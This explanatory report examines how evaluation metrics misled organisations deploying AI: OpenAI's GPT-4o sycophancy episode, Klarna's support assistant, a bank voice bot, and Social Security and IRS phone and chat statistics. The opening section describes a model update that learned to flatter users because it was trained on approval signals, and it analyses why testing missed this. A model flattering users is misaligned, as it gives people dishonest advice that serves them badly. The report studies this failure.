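Two changes can pass when tested separately but fail when combined. In a simplified example, a user describes a weak business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter them. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Each change moves 20 per cent of the total weight from the main signal to approval. The candid reply still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher after both.

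| Weight on user approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% (either change alone) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% (both changes) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training would favour the candid reply after either change, but the flattering reply after both.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because these were partly the same kind of feedback that the training had tried to improve, a good result was weak evidence that the feedback was safe to optimise. Controlled experiments have since found that people rate flattering advice highly even when it serves them badly.

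OpenAI's goal specification was right about sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages flattery. Staff had also discussed the risk for some time, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before deployment tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered the decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

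The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers have doubts about eight in ten of the bad updates and three in ten of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would doubt 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so fewer than a quarter of their doubts would be about bad updates. A vague doubt is a good reason to delay a launch and look for the cause, but not to cancel it. Reading the responses that got the most approval in the A/B test would have been a quick way to look, much as Gui and colleagues' work on high-scoring answers suggests.

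OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored early use and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but the flattery was also easy to notice, and an update with milder flattery might have kept its good ratings for months.

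The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with answers that people come to regret, but not with harm they never notice. The longer account added several promises:

- OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the evidence was only qualitative.
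- Its checks before deployment would include tests for sycophancy.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its release.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its August 2025 statement of what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback, but it gave too little detail for outsiders to check the claim. Outsiders can easily check the promise about announcements against the release notes, but the promise to block launches is much harder to check because the public would normally never hear of an update that testers had stopped.

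### Klarna's support assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, judged its support assistant on more than cost, at least in public. In early 2024, after the assistant's first month, Klarna announced results that FF News reprinted in *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it about as highly as staff and finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 per cent.

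In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". By then the company had gone more than a year without hiring while it concentrated on AI, according to *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), The Star's reprint of the interview. Siemiatkowski now wanted customers always to be able to talk to a person.

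The interview contains no figures for the drop in quality, so it is unclear which of the 2024 measures, if any, misled the company. The satisfaction score may have, because an assistant that takes the easy questions can match the staff's average while giving worse service. Suppose 200 of every 300 questions are easy, and staff average 4.5 stars on easy questions and 3.9 on hard ones, or 4.3 overall. If the assistant takes over the easy questions and averages 3.9, it is "on par" with the staff, who now answer only hard questions, but the overall average falls to 3.9. The interview does not show that this happened at Klarna, but comparing scores on the same kinds of question would have shown whether it did.

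The figure of 700 agents also depends on how Klarna converted chats into jobs. If each of the 2.3 million chats had taken 11 minutes of one person's time, Klarna would have needed about 2,600 people working 160 hours each that month. With 700 people, each chat would get only about three minutes. The 700 figure might be right if staff handle several chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included waiting, but it is an estimate of labour saved rather than a count of jobs.

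News reports often overstate this change by describing it as a company giving up on AI and rehiring people. The new scheme began with two people, and Klarna hoped it would eventually replace a few thousand human agents who already worked for it through outside firms. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from these freelance agents, the company was still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks, and March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, presented the change as a refinement. The case is fairly good evidence that Klarna's management came to think it had given cost too much weight, but weak evidence that the assistant served customers badly.

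### Forty-five jobs at an Australian bank

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot to sort incoming calls, according to *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025). In late July 2025, the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. The bank based this decision on that single number and reversed it within weeks.

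The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, however, reports that staff saw calls increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant after all. It apologised and said it was reviewing its internal processes. The union says the 45 workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

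The bank's and the union's accounts could both be true, although the union called the bank's claim about calls a lie. Suppose demand rises by 5,000 calls a week and the bot handles 2,000. The bot has saved staff 2,000 calls, but they still take 3,000 more than before. According to the union, management admitted that it hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months. The number of calls the bot saves helps in judging the bot, but staffing decisions require a forecast of the calls that will still reach people.

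Even with steady demand, 2,000 calls seem too few to justify 45 job cuts. At ten minutes each, they take about 333 hours, or a week's work for 11 people who each spend 30 hours on the phone. To occupy 45 people, each call would have to last about 40 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing that number, and neither its statement nor the union's account gives the weekly call totals needed to check it.

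The decision also didn't fit the bank's stated purpose. ITPro reports that the bot was meant to handle simple requests so that staff could spend more time on complicated ones. If that worked, the bank should have expected the remaining calls to be longer on average, so it needed to measure the time staff spent on calls as well as the number of calls.

### Callers "served" by Social Security

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reports how many callers its national phone line has served. In 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the agency's phone figures, and its head agreed to an outside review. The SSA Office of the Inspector General published the review as *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

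The auditors found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. In the year to September 2025, the Social Security Administration served 68 million callers, 65 per cent more than the year before. The agency highlighted that increase in its announcement of the audit (Social Security Administration, 2025).

"Served" includes every caller whom the automated system handled without passing them to an employee, which is close to containment. The audit's totals and monthly averages make it possible to estimate how much of the increase came from automation:

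| Callers served | Year to September 2024 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By automation | 3.6 million | 34.7 million |
| By employees | 37.5 million | 33.1 million |
| Total | 41.1 million | 67.8 million |

The estimate for 2024 is rough, because the agency used a different phone system that year and the auditors didn't check its figures. But automation seems to account for the whole increase, and employees probably served fewer people than before.

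The agency has little direct evidence that the automated system, which includes a chatbot with answers to 74 common questions, gave callers what they needed. In its survey after calls, 87 per cent of respondents said their issue was resolved on first contact, but callers who speak only to the automated system don't get the survey. They can leave feedback on the agency's website, but it collects comments about all the agency's services together.

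The agency had also overcounted automated calls because, until April 2025, it counted each automated response as a call. Somebody who asked about a replacement card and then about a local office was recorded as two calls. The auditors describe the figures for May to September as accurate. It is unclear whether the agency recounted the earlier months in its annual total.

Reported waiting times depended just as much on how they were defined. The agency's main measure, the average speed of answer, counts only time spent on hold. A caller who accepts the first offer of a callback is recorded as waiting zero minutes.

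| Month | Average speed of answer | Average for callers who stayed on hold | Average wait for a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes | 109 minutes |
| January 2025 | 30 minutes | 100 minutes | 152 minutes |
| September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 62 minutes |

All three fell over the year, so the main measure showed the correct trend. But it averaged 15 minutes for the year, while callers who reached an employee waited an average of about 93 minutes, including callback time. Waiting for a callback is much less tiresome than staying on hold, so it is reasonable to report the two separately. In July 2025, however, the agency removed the callback wait from its public performance page and kept the average speed of answer. Its staff told the auditors that the page reflected what its changing leaders thought mattered most to the public.

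About 25 million calls ended without service, and none of them affected the average. Some callers hung up or got a busy message. Others accepted a callback that the agency cancelled because nobody had made it by the end of the day.

### Tax chats with no measure of success

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had many statistics on its chat service for people with unpaid taxes, but no performance measures. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the IRS made its live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing whether it worked.

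Taxpayers reach the IRS's live chat with employees through a chatbot that gives preprogrammed replies. When a chat ends, the employee records a code. The code "Resolved or deflected" covers both chats in which the employee answered the question and those in which the employee sent the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. The agency left out taxpayers who gave up before reaching an employee. In the 2023 and 2024 records, 290,181 chats had the resolved code and 136,838 taxpayers had given up. Including those taxpayers lowers the resolution rate from 58 per cent to 46 per cent. The number of abandoned chats tripled between the two years, so an analysis that excluded them would have missed most of the growth in unresolved chats.

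Neither rate is reliable, because some employees recorded several codes for one chat and others recorded none. Managers knew that the codes didn't match the number of chats but hadn't looked into why. The reports also showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the software allowed only three. IRS technology staff suspected that employees weren't closing finished chats, which the software then left open for up to four hours. If chats took ten minutes but one in 20 stayed open for four hours, the recorded average would be 21.5 minutes, more than double the actual length.

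IRS officials linked a drop in phone calls to chatbots, but they hadn't analysed the chatbots' performance, so they couldn't show that the chatbots had caused it. When the auditors typed 53 terms into one chatbot, it failed to recognise 44 of them or gave an inadequate answer. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked whether the information had helped and told taxpayers that the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service, but officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

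The IRS agreed with all nine of the auditors' recommendations. It reported that it had already acted on four, for example by starting formal reviews of employees' chats, and that it had corrected the chatbot's broken links and inadequate answers. To meet the recommendation on performance measures, it plans to study its existing data and suggest possible measures. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, asked the agency to adopt by the end of the 2026 fiscal year a measure for chatbots and voice bots that includes whether the IRS resolved the taxpayer's issue.
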